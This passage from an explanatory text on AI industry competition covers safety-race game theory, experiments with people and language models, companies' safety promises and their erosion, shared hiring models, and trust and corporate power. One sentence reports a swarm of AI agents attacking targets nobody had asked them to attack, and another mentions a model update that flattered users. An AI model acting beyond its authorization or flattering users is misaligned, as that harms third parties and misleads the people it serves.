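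Over nine rounds, two companies that always play Safe expect 50 + 9 × 1.0 = 59 each. Two companies that always play Unsafe expect (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2.0) = 68(1 − p) each. If one always plays Unsafe and the other always plays Safe, the Unsafe company wins the whole prize and expects (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p), while the Safe company gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

| Maximum risk p | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
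|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When p is above 13.2%, both companies do better if they both choose Safe than if they both choose Unsafe. But up to 51.5%, each company would gain by switching to Unsafe while its rival stays Safe, so both choose Unsafe and end up worse off. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each company does best by matching its rival's choice. Safe is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only when p is above 92.1%.

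These thresholds apply to a company that never changes its choice. A company can instead play Unsafe once and Safe afterwards, and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with p = 90%, its risk of a setback is only 10%, and its expected payoff is 0.9 × (100 + 2.4 + 8) = 99.4 instead of 59. A company that always plays Safe is therefore easy to exploit even when the danger is extreme. At that level of risk, the only stable strategy among the four that Fernández Domingos and Han consider is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

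### What people did in the experiment

The researchers recruited 471 people online to play the game in pairs, and 340 finished. Winning the race was worth £2. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 56% when it was 60%, and 56% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. (They added the 10% condition later, and the difference between it and the others was barely significant.)

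People responded much more clearly to their rivals. The odds that someone would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that one company's shortcuts give others a reason to take them too, though the result is only a correlation.

The finding in the paper's title, that people take more risk when they fall behind, has weaker support. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for the player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. When the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further behind was associated with lower odds of choosing Unsafe. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so a new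 experiment would need to confirm the result.

The setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. When a catastrophe also hurts rivals and the public, the company that caused it bears only part of the harm, so companies might be more reckless than the players were. But they might also be more careful, because they have lawyers, reputations to protect and more than two minutes to decide.

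### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%, but their styles of play varied much more than any one model's.

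These figures don't support ranking the models by safety. The researchers tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. They did not report the same test for the seven models. The models' play also depended heavily on their instructions. In the models given a full range of personalities, going from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

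In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). With risk-seeking instructions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading, probably because a model that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. The human results may be distorted in a similar way.

### Who gives up the computing power

Any increase in safety research has to take computing power from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Its model has a single developer and a regulator that wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe. At full speed, the developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The regulator may not delay any new capability by more than 12 months or reduce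 service to customers beyond a set limit.

In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received during the race, or about two months' worth. The developer spends most of the diverted computing power early, when it is worth least to customers and the resulting safety knowledge can protect every later model. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

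Taking the extra safety computing from customers does less harm here than taking it from capability research, because slower research would hurt customers too. They would wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research frees when the race ends. This holds if customers would receive more than 63.5% of all computing power after the race. Below that share, capability research should contribute as well.

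Actual spending may support the opposite conclusion. Gan calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing went on something other than serving paying customers. When research's share is above 64%, a company loses less by taking computing power from capability research than from customers, because a cut to research then causes less delay. The model also has no competitor that could serve the customers whose computing power was taken. A real company that diverted computing power from customers would keep its place in the race but might lose their business, and it could avoid that loss only if its rivals had to do the same.

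### Do the assumptions fit the AI industry?

In most of the models, companies race once for a single prize. Real AI companies earn money throughout, and customers who switch to a better AI system can switch again a few months later. A company has less reason to take risks for a lead that lasts only a few months, though it has to keep defending that lead. Gan's results depend on how much arriving early matters. In the main case, a developer that arrives a year before two rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three arrive together. Halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also questions whether the winner of an international race would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. But companies act on what they expect to win, so even a mistaken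 belief in a large prize can sustain a race.

The basic model also counts only the winner's safety. In practice, several companies release powerful systems, and any of them could cause harm. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that if a loser's AI can also cause disaster, and disaster is very likely, mutual pausing can become the only equilibrium. A company has little reason to win the race if it expects a rival's system to cause a disaster that wipes out the gains.

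A third assumption is that safety work slows a product down without making it better. This assumption fits filters against biological weapons, but reliability helps sell a product, so competition can increase spending on it. The race models are therefore of little use for predicting whether companies will reduce ordinary errors, but more useful for predicting whether they will pay to prevent rare disasters that mostly harm other people.

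Liability could change the result if it makes each company pay for the damage it causes. In the table of Gan's results, the risk falls from 75% to 33% when developers count all the hazard they add to the industry, even though they still compete. Courts could reduce the risk further by making companies pay for harm to the public, which Gan's developers ignore. But no company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, so liability works best for moderate harms such as leaked records or faulty medical advice.

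Reputation works in a similar way if customers find out that a company has ignored safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), companies that ignore safety are exposed with some probability and then earn nothing. If that rule applied to a single round of the payoff table, an Unsafe company facing a Safe rival would expect to earn 2.4 × (1 − q), where q is the chance of exposure. Playing Safe would earn 1.0, so it is better only if q exceeds 58%. Counting the final prize would raise that threshold, unless an exposed company lost the prize too. Few hidden weaknesses in AI systems are likely to be discovered that reliably.

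Rivals also need to see what the others are doing before they can reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can develop capabilities in secret, because a longer delay before release lets a cheater build a bigger lead. Openness has mixed effects in the basic model, where a leader that learns it is far ahead can spend more on safety, but one that learns the race is close has to spend less. Gan finds that this problem disappears if every developer publishes its capability research immediately, since nobody can then get ahead. But real companies would publish late or hold some results back, and foreign competitors could read whatever they released.

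Safety effort is harder to observe than capability. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but have more difficulty telling safety research from capability research. The same experiment can serve both purposes, so a company could meet a quota for safety computing with work that also helps it get ahead of its competitors.

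## What AI companies promised and what they did under pressure

A developer can try to resist competitive pressure by promising in advance how it will behave. Many frontier developers have published a *safety framework*, a set of rules on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. Some have also signed joint statements or pledged resources to safety research. These promises are easy to make but harder to keep once a model is ready for sale and a promised precaution would hold it back.

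### What makes a promise binding

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a promise. Outsiders would notice with probability d, and the company would then lose L in fines, customers or staff. If it cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

d × L > G.

If keeping a promise would cost a company $1 billion in delayed sales, and outsiders would notice half of all breaches, the penalty for a detected breach has to exceed $2 billion to deter a breach.

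The formula suggests three tests of a promise. The first is whether outsiders can tell if the company has kept it. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report, but whether its safeguards are "adequate" depends on who judges them. The second is whether anyone else can enforce the promise. A court or a large customer can raise L, but a company that is free to rewrite its promise can avoid a breach by changing the text first. The third is whether the promise lapses if a rival drops its precautions, since that rival may attract customers and so raise G.

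A promise that lapses in this way can still be strong. As in the two-company race, a company that copies its rivals can discourage them from cheating, provided they can see what it is doing.

### Exceptions in the safety frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its rules for releasing dangerous models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the release of any model that could add significantly to one of three dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The Decoder notes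 that the adjustment must also not increase the overall risk.

There is a reasonable case for the exception. If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, OpenAI's filters prevent fewer attacks but still cost it customers. But OpenAI itself judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. An internal group advises, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of its board oversees them. The exception also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standard. (Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar exception, along with a promise to press the US government for regulation if the company ever used it.)

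OpenAI also loosened its rules in a way that did not depend on what competitors did. According to Fortune (2025), the same revision made testing for disinformation risks voluntary instead of mandatory. OpenAI said it would handle those risks through its terms of use.

A company can also test less thoroughly without changing its framework. The Decoder connects the revision with reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers got only days, while GPT-4's testers got months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, since a program can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. But less than two weeks later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and that update had done well in automated tests.

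### Safety teams and the resources they were promised

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept this promise because they could not see how it used its computers. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

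One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing so. In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI.

A company can close a safety team without cutting its safety work. Researchers who sit with the engineers building a product may influence it more than a separate department would. To know whether the work was cut or only reorganised, an outsider would need to know how many people still do it, how much computing power they get, and whether they can stop a release. OpenAI published none of this information for the team it dissolved.

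### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, the company dropped this unilateral commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. In the new policy, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

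A report on pausing AI, summarised by Fudan University, gives the same argument in more detail. It says that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially, and the dangerous systems arrive anyway. A pause should therefore depend on well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopping together, with checks that they have stopped. This argument shows that a lone pause would achieve less than a joint one, but a lone pause could still prevent an accident at the company that pauses.

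In November 2026, more than a thousand people signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In Anthropic's favour, it gave up the promise openly instead of breaking it in secret. But people now have to allow for the chance that the company will withdraw any new promise too.

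### The proposal to pace the frontier

By the summer of 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask their employers to stop anything.

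In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI agreed that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". The reply gives no criteria for deciding when that time has come, so it is hard to hold OpenAI to it. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described an apparent lull at the frontier but found no formal agreement behind it. Proposals under discussion at the time included White House vetting of models before release and an industry-wide body to test them, which Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had suggested.

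Some companies had temporarily slowed down by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also wanted companies to use the time to put serious preventative controls in place.

Anthropic's chief executive then made a more definite proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. He also cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

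The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the part of the plan involving evaluators. That promise is easier to observe than most because people inside the company could check whether Anthropic keeps its other promises. The parts that would slow anyone down depended on rivals and governments.

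The leaders of OpenAI and other developers also made commitments, and experts assessed them within days in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the commitments a rare moment of agreement but pointed to other forces still pushing for speed. Competition law is another obstacle. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict supply, so companies that delayed their products together could be accused of running a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

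In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. This shows that the September proposal did little to restrain Anthropic, though the company broke no promise, because Amodei had asked for everyone to slow down together.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's postponed share offering

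On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release.
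2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary, sets no deadline and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditors' reports go to the board, so the public may never learn that a company has failed an audit. Directors can dismiss an executive who ignores the findings, but they also answer to shareholders, who may want the product on sale.

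The accord has one advantage over earlier promises, which is that no main American developer has to bear the cost of an audit alone, because they all signed it. However, no Chinese developer signed, and the accord sets no limit on speed, where pressure from rivals is strongest.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" and said it should give customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei also called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned," but customers can reward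 companies only for safety they can see.

On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This reason makes sense, because a company without public shareholders faces less pressure to show growth every quarter. But Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and those investors will want a return too. OpenAI's heavy losses that quarter also gave it a financial reason to wait. The postponement would be easier to assess if OpenAI had said which safety decisions it meant.

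### The dismissals at OpenAI

Ten days after the accord, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

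Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly right, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The dispute would be easier to settle with the messages, the exact wording of the rules, and evidence of how OpenAI treated employees who mishandled information unrelated to safety. Either way, the case matters for outside audits, because evaluators learn where to look partly from a company's own staff, and staff who fear for their jobs will tell them less.

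### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

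Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. The effect on safety looks much smaller when measured only by the extra time before dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

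That figure doesn't measure what Anthropic said the delay was for. Six weeks of security work could stop a thief from copying the model, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The stronger criticism is that outsiders don't know what the company achieved in those weeks or what standard it has to meet before training begins.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Forecasters have estimated the effects of both waiting periods.

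| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | – |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks for AI that automates AI research, 4 weeks for AI that automates nearly all office work | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | – | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months for AI that automates AI research, 3.5–5 months for AI that automates nearly all office work | – |

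Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that waiting has a limited effect because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than people.) Their estimates aren't independent of Lifland's, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. The estimates also assume that the company keeps waiting as AI takes over more of its research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

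In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By Gould and Bostock's figures, the 14-day wait provides about a tenth of one year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer almost indescribably inadequate. Lifland is less critical, calling its effect "non-negligible" and seeing value in practising the technique.

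The table below applies the three tests to the main promises.

| Promise | Can outsiders observe it? | Who can enforce it? | What if a rival defects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power (2023) | No | Nobody outside OpenAI | No stated exception |
| OpenAI's safety framework (2025) | In part, through published test results | OpenAI's leaders and board | OpenAI may lower its requirements |
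| Anthropic's access for evaluators (2026) | Yes, if the evaluators may publish | Nobody, though evaluators can complain | Anthropic's promise does not depend on rivals |
| White House accord (2026) | Mainly by auditors and boards | Each company's board | No provision |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (2026) | Only by evaluators inside the company | Nobody outside Anthropic | Anthropic can end the experiment |

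None of these promises, when made, gave an outsider the power to penalize the company for breaking it. New state laws have since begun to attach fines to some safety rules. Anthropic's delay in November was different because the company hadn't promised it. The delay came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and was a small version of what that commitment had required.

### Restraint, publicity or advantage over rivals

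People who follow the industry disagree about why its leaders ask to be slowed down. On the most charitable reading, the leaders mean it, but competition keeps them from slowing down much alone. Amodei describes commercial competition as a "race to the bottom" and hopes to counter it by example. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the company delayed its first Claude model by about six months, when it had far fewer competitors. A delay of six months then and six weeks now is what one would expect from a company that wants to be careful but has more to lose by waiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but argues that it also encourages others to race by staying at the front.

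A more sceptical reading is that talk of restraint helps to sell shares. Amodei's September essay appeared about two weeks before Anthropic's draft prospectus leaked to the press. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions of dollars may not be the best pitch to investors. If every developer slowed down, each could spend less on training without falling behind the others. The training delay fits this reading less well, because Amodei announced it after the shares had started trading. But a company still cares about its share price after a sale, and Anthropic's shares rose on that day's news.

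Others suspect that the leading companies want to burden cheaper competitors. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this charge, known as *regulatory capture*, among the first reactions to the employees' statement, and finds some merit in it. If new rules cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.07% of its revenue, at its third-quarter rate, while a competitor with $500 million in annual revenue would pay 10%. Amodei also supports tighter controls on exporting advanced chips to China, where several companies give away capable models that compete with Anthropic's. His stated reason is to keep authoritarian governments from building powerful AI first.

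Other parts of Amodei's programme are harder to explain as self-interest. Large companies usually prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but he wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants the government to be able to block the release and internal use of dangerous models. Such powers would most constrain the companies developing frontier models, including Anthropic. Amodei writes that Anthropic has advocated regulation even when this brought accusations of hype or regulatory capture.

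The three motives can coexist, and a rule that helps Anthropic may still protect the public, but each motive should lead to different behavior. A company that sincerely wants to slow down should accept rules that burden it more than they burden its rivals, and should slow down further once those rivals are bound too. If it mainly wants publicity, its restraint should weaken once investors stop paying attention. If it wants to burden competitors, it should resist exemptions for small developers and oppose rules that apply only to the largest companies. Its lobbying records, including the amendments it requests in private, would be better evidence than its chief executive's essays.

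Anthropic's internal schedule would be the most useful evidence of how much the company gave up by delaying the training run. If it was short of chips or still preparing its training data, the run would have started late anyway, and it gave up little. If everything was ready in November, it gave up six weeks in a race it expected to win or lose by a few months. Evaluators working inside the company could find out which is true and publish the answer if Anthropic lets them.

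## Social effects that tests of a single system miss

Evaluators inside an AI company can examine its models, safeguards and schedule and still miss harm that depends on how many people use a model or how much power its owner has. A hiring program may be accurate, secure and fair to both men and women, and still do damage if every employer in a city buys it.

### Costs that fall on strangers

An *externality*, a cost or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller, doesn't show up in a company's profit. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a change that prevents $5 million of harm to strangers and earns the developer an extra $1 million. The change is worth making, but the developer would lose $1 million. Better information might solve the lemons problem, but it would not solve this one, because a customer who knows about the harm still has no reason to pay to protect strangers.

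Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the harm it does to society, while competition pushes them to release ever more capable systems. For example, a vendor sells hiring software to an employer, but the applicant suffers when the software makes a mistake.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the share of people whom all ten reject is

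0.5^10 = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%.

If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, each applicant gets the same answer ten times, and the share rejected by all ten is 50%. A test of any one employer's model could give the same results whether or not the employers share a model, because each employer still rejects half the applicants.

If ten independent models each wrongly reject 10% of qualified people, all ten will reject only one qualified person in ten billion. If the ten decisions instead come from one shared model with the same error rate, one in ten will be rejected every time. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this effect *outcome homogenization* and suggests that it also grows when systems share only some of their components.

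*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured how often ten language models, each from a different developer, would reject the same person. The researchers wrote 760 job vacancies across 76 occupations and had each model choose between two invented candidates for every vacancy. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They tested each model before and after *post-training*, the stage in which a developer takes a model that can only continue text and teaches it to follow instructions.

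The two candidates were equally strong on average, so the models should have rejected about half, as in the example. This allows a rough comparison.

| Case | Rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| Ten independent employers | 0.1% |
| Ten models before post-training | 5.6% |
| The same ten models after post-training | 17.3% |
| One shared model | 50% |

Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience fitted the job, which probably explains most of the increased agreement. An employer that tested a single model would therefore have seen an improvement. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. Depending on race, sex and age, the share of candidates whom all ten rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. (Some of these candidates were simply weaker than their rivals, so the figures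 don't count mistakes.)

Buying from different vendors helps only if their models give different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found somewhat more exclusion when all firms used one company's models, or all used the latest models, than when firms picked models at random.

### Evidence from real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Pymetrics had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model, and it reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days.

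Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which was also more than chance would predict.

The researchers then had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people who applied only to positions related to their earlier choices would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

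Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections were about as scattered as chance predicts. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had made the applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so several employers can have good reasons to reject the same person.

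The pymetrics data also showed harm that a broader test had missed. US regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

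### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that sharing a model does not leave more people without work. Suppose 1,000 people apply to ten employers with 50 jobs each. Once the best-ranked applicants have accepted jobs, the remaining employers move down their lists, so 500 people get work and 500 don't, whether or not the employers share a model. The 50% in the earlier example is therefore the share of people who fail every employer's first screening, not the share who end up unemployed.

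A shared model can still change *who* goes without a job. Hedden and Raghavan show that whether it excludes a whole social group, as critics fear, depends on the models available. If every model ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would guarantee that a group lost out. If none did, sharing one would prevent this, while a mixture of models could still exclude a group by bad luck. A single biased model may also be easier to find and correct than dozens.

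They are more concerned that employers who share a model lose the benefit of several independent judgements. These employers also learn less about unfamiliar kinds of candidates, because none of them tries hiring one.

The objection is right about a single round of hiring. Over a career, though, employers who share a model could reject the same people year after year, while employers using different models would spread the rejections more widely. That matters because long unemployment uses up people's savings and damages their health, and repeated rejection can lead them to stop looking for work. Neither the pymetrics study nor the experiment with language models followed people long enough to measure this.

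### Angel's argument about power

A company whose model screens applicants for hundreds of employers has power over who gets work, and a fairness test doesn't measure that power. In *The Legal Life of Trust* (March 2026), María Angel argues that the idea of "trustworthy AI" draws attention away from such power.

Angel starts from earlier debates about privacy and online platforms, in which people asked organisations to be trustworthy. Privacy scholars wanted companies that hold personal data to owe legal duties to their users, and platforms set up "Trust & Safety" teams. These organisations had clear legal identities, so lawmakers could place obligations on them.

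"Trustworthy AI" shifts trust from the organisation to the AI system itself. Audits, benchmarks and safety training all focus on how the system performs, and they reveal much less about how its owner behaves.

Angel then argues that trust involves unequal power and vulnerability, and that both are overlooked when only the artefact has to be trustworthy. Power comes to mean computing capacity and vulnerability the risk of a malfunction, so monopoly, the manipulation of citizens and damage to democracy no longer seem to be questions of trust. Angel wants regulators to look instead at companies' incentives and conduct, and at the wider system that gives companies their power.

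The last step is the most convincing. Alglave's passport assistant could pass every privacy and accuracy test, but if the passport office had closed its counter, the grandmother would still depend on the assistant's owner. The owner could then double the price without changing any of the test results.

The contrast with the past is less clear because, as Angel acknowledges, platforms largely governed themselves until recently. An organisation with a legal identity is easier to hold responsible, but that doesn't mean anyone held the platforms responsible.

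Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, reach a similar conclusion from Ubuntu, an African philosophy that defines people through their relationships. They argue that placing trust in artefacts can obscure the responsibility of the people who make them. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that meets every standard. On this view, more certificates won't necessarily earn their trust, and the company shouldn't treat their distrust as an error to correct.

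### Services that seem like friends

In *AI and Trust* (December 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that governments should regulate AI's owners. He distinguishes *interpersonal trust*, which depends on a person's character, from *social trust*, which depends on laws and technology that make strangers predictable. Asking a friend to deliver a parcel relies on interpersonal trust, while using the post office relies on social trust.

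Schneier argues that people often treat companies as friends when they are services, and that chatbots will make this mistake more common because they talk like people. A company can profit from this mistake. For example, its chatbot might seem to be on the user's side but recommend a hotel because the hotel pays the company. Schneier concludes that the law should restrict the companies, since AI systems cannot be responsible for anything.

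The three-week experiment on flattery gives some support to the first part of this argument. Participants ended up almost as inclined to take personal problems to a flattering chatbot as to friends and family.

*Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) describes how the European Union's draft AI Act would require companies that provide high-risk systems to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Schneier therefore goes too far in accusing lawmakers of regulating the AI systems and not the people behind them. However, the draft's requirements mostly concern the risks of a particular system, so they do little about the market power that worries Angel.

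### Khan and Pozen's objection

Schneier also wants companies that hold personal data to become *fiduciaries*, with a legal duty to act in the interests of the people they serve, as doctors and lawyers must. The law professor Jack Balkin had proposed this for companies such as Facebook and Google. The duties would be loyalty, confidentiality and care, according to LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*.

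Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that fiduciary duties to users could make corporate power look respectable without reducing it. A duty of loyalty governs how a company treats each user, but it doesn't make a dominant company smaller or stop it from earning its money through surveillance. They fear the proposal would make people complacent about this power and lead lawmakers to give up on stronger regulation too early. They also think the duty to users would undercut directors' duties to shareholders.

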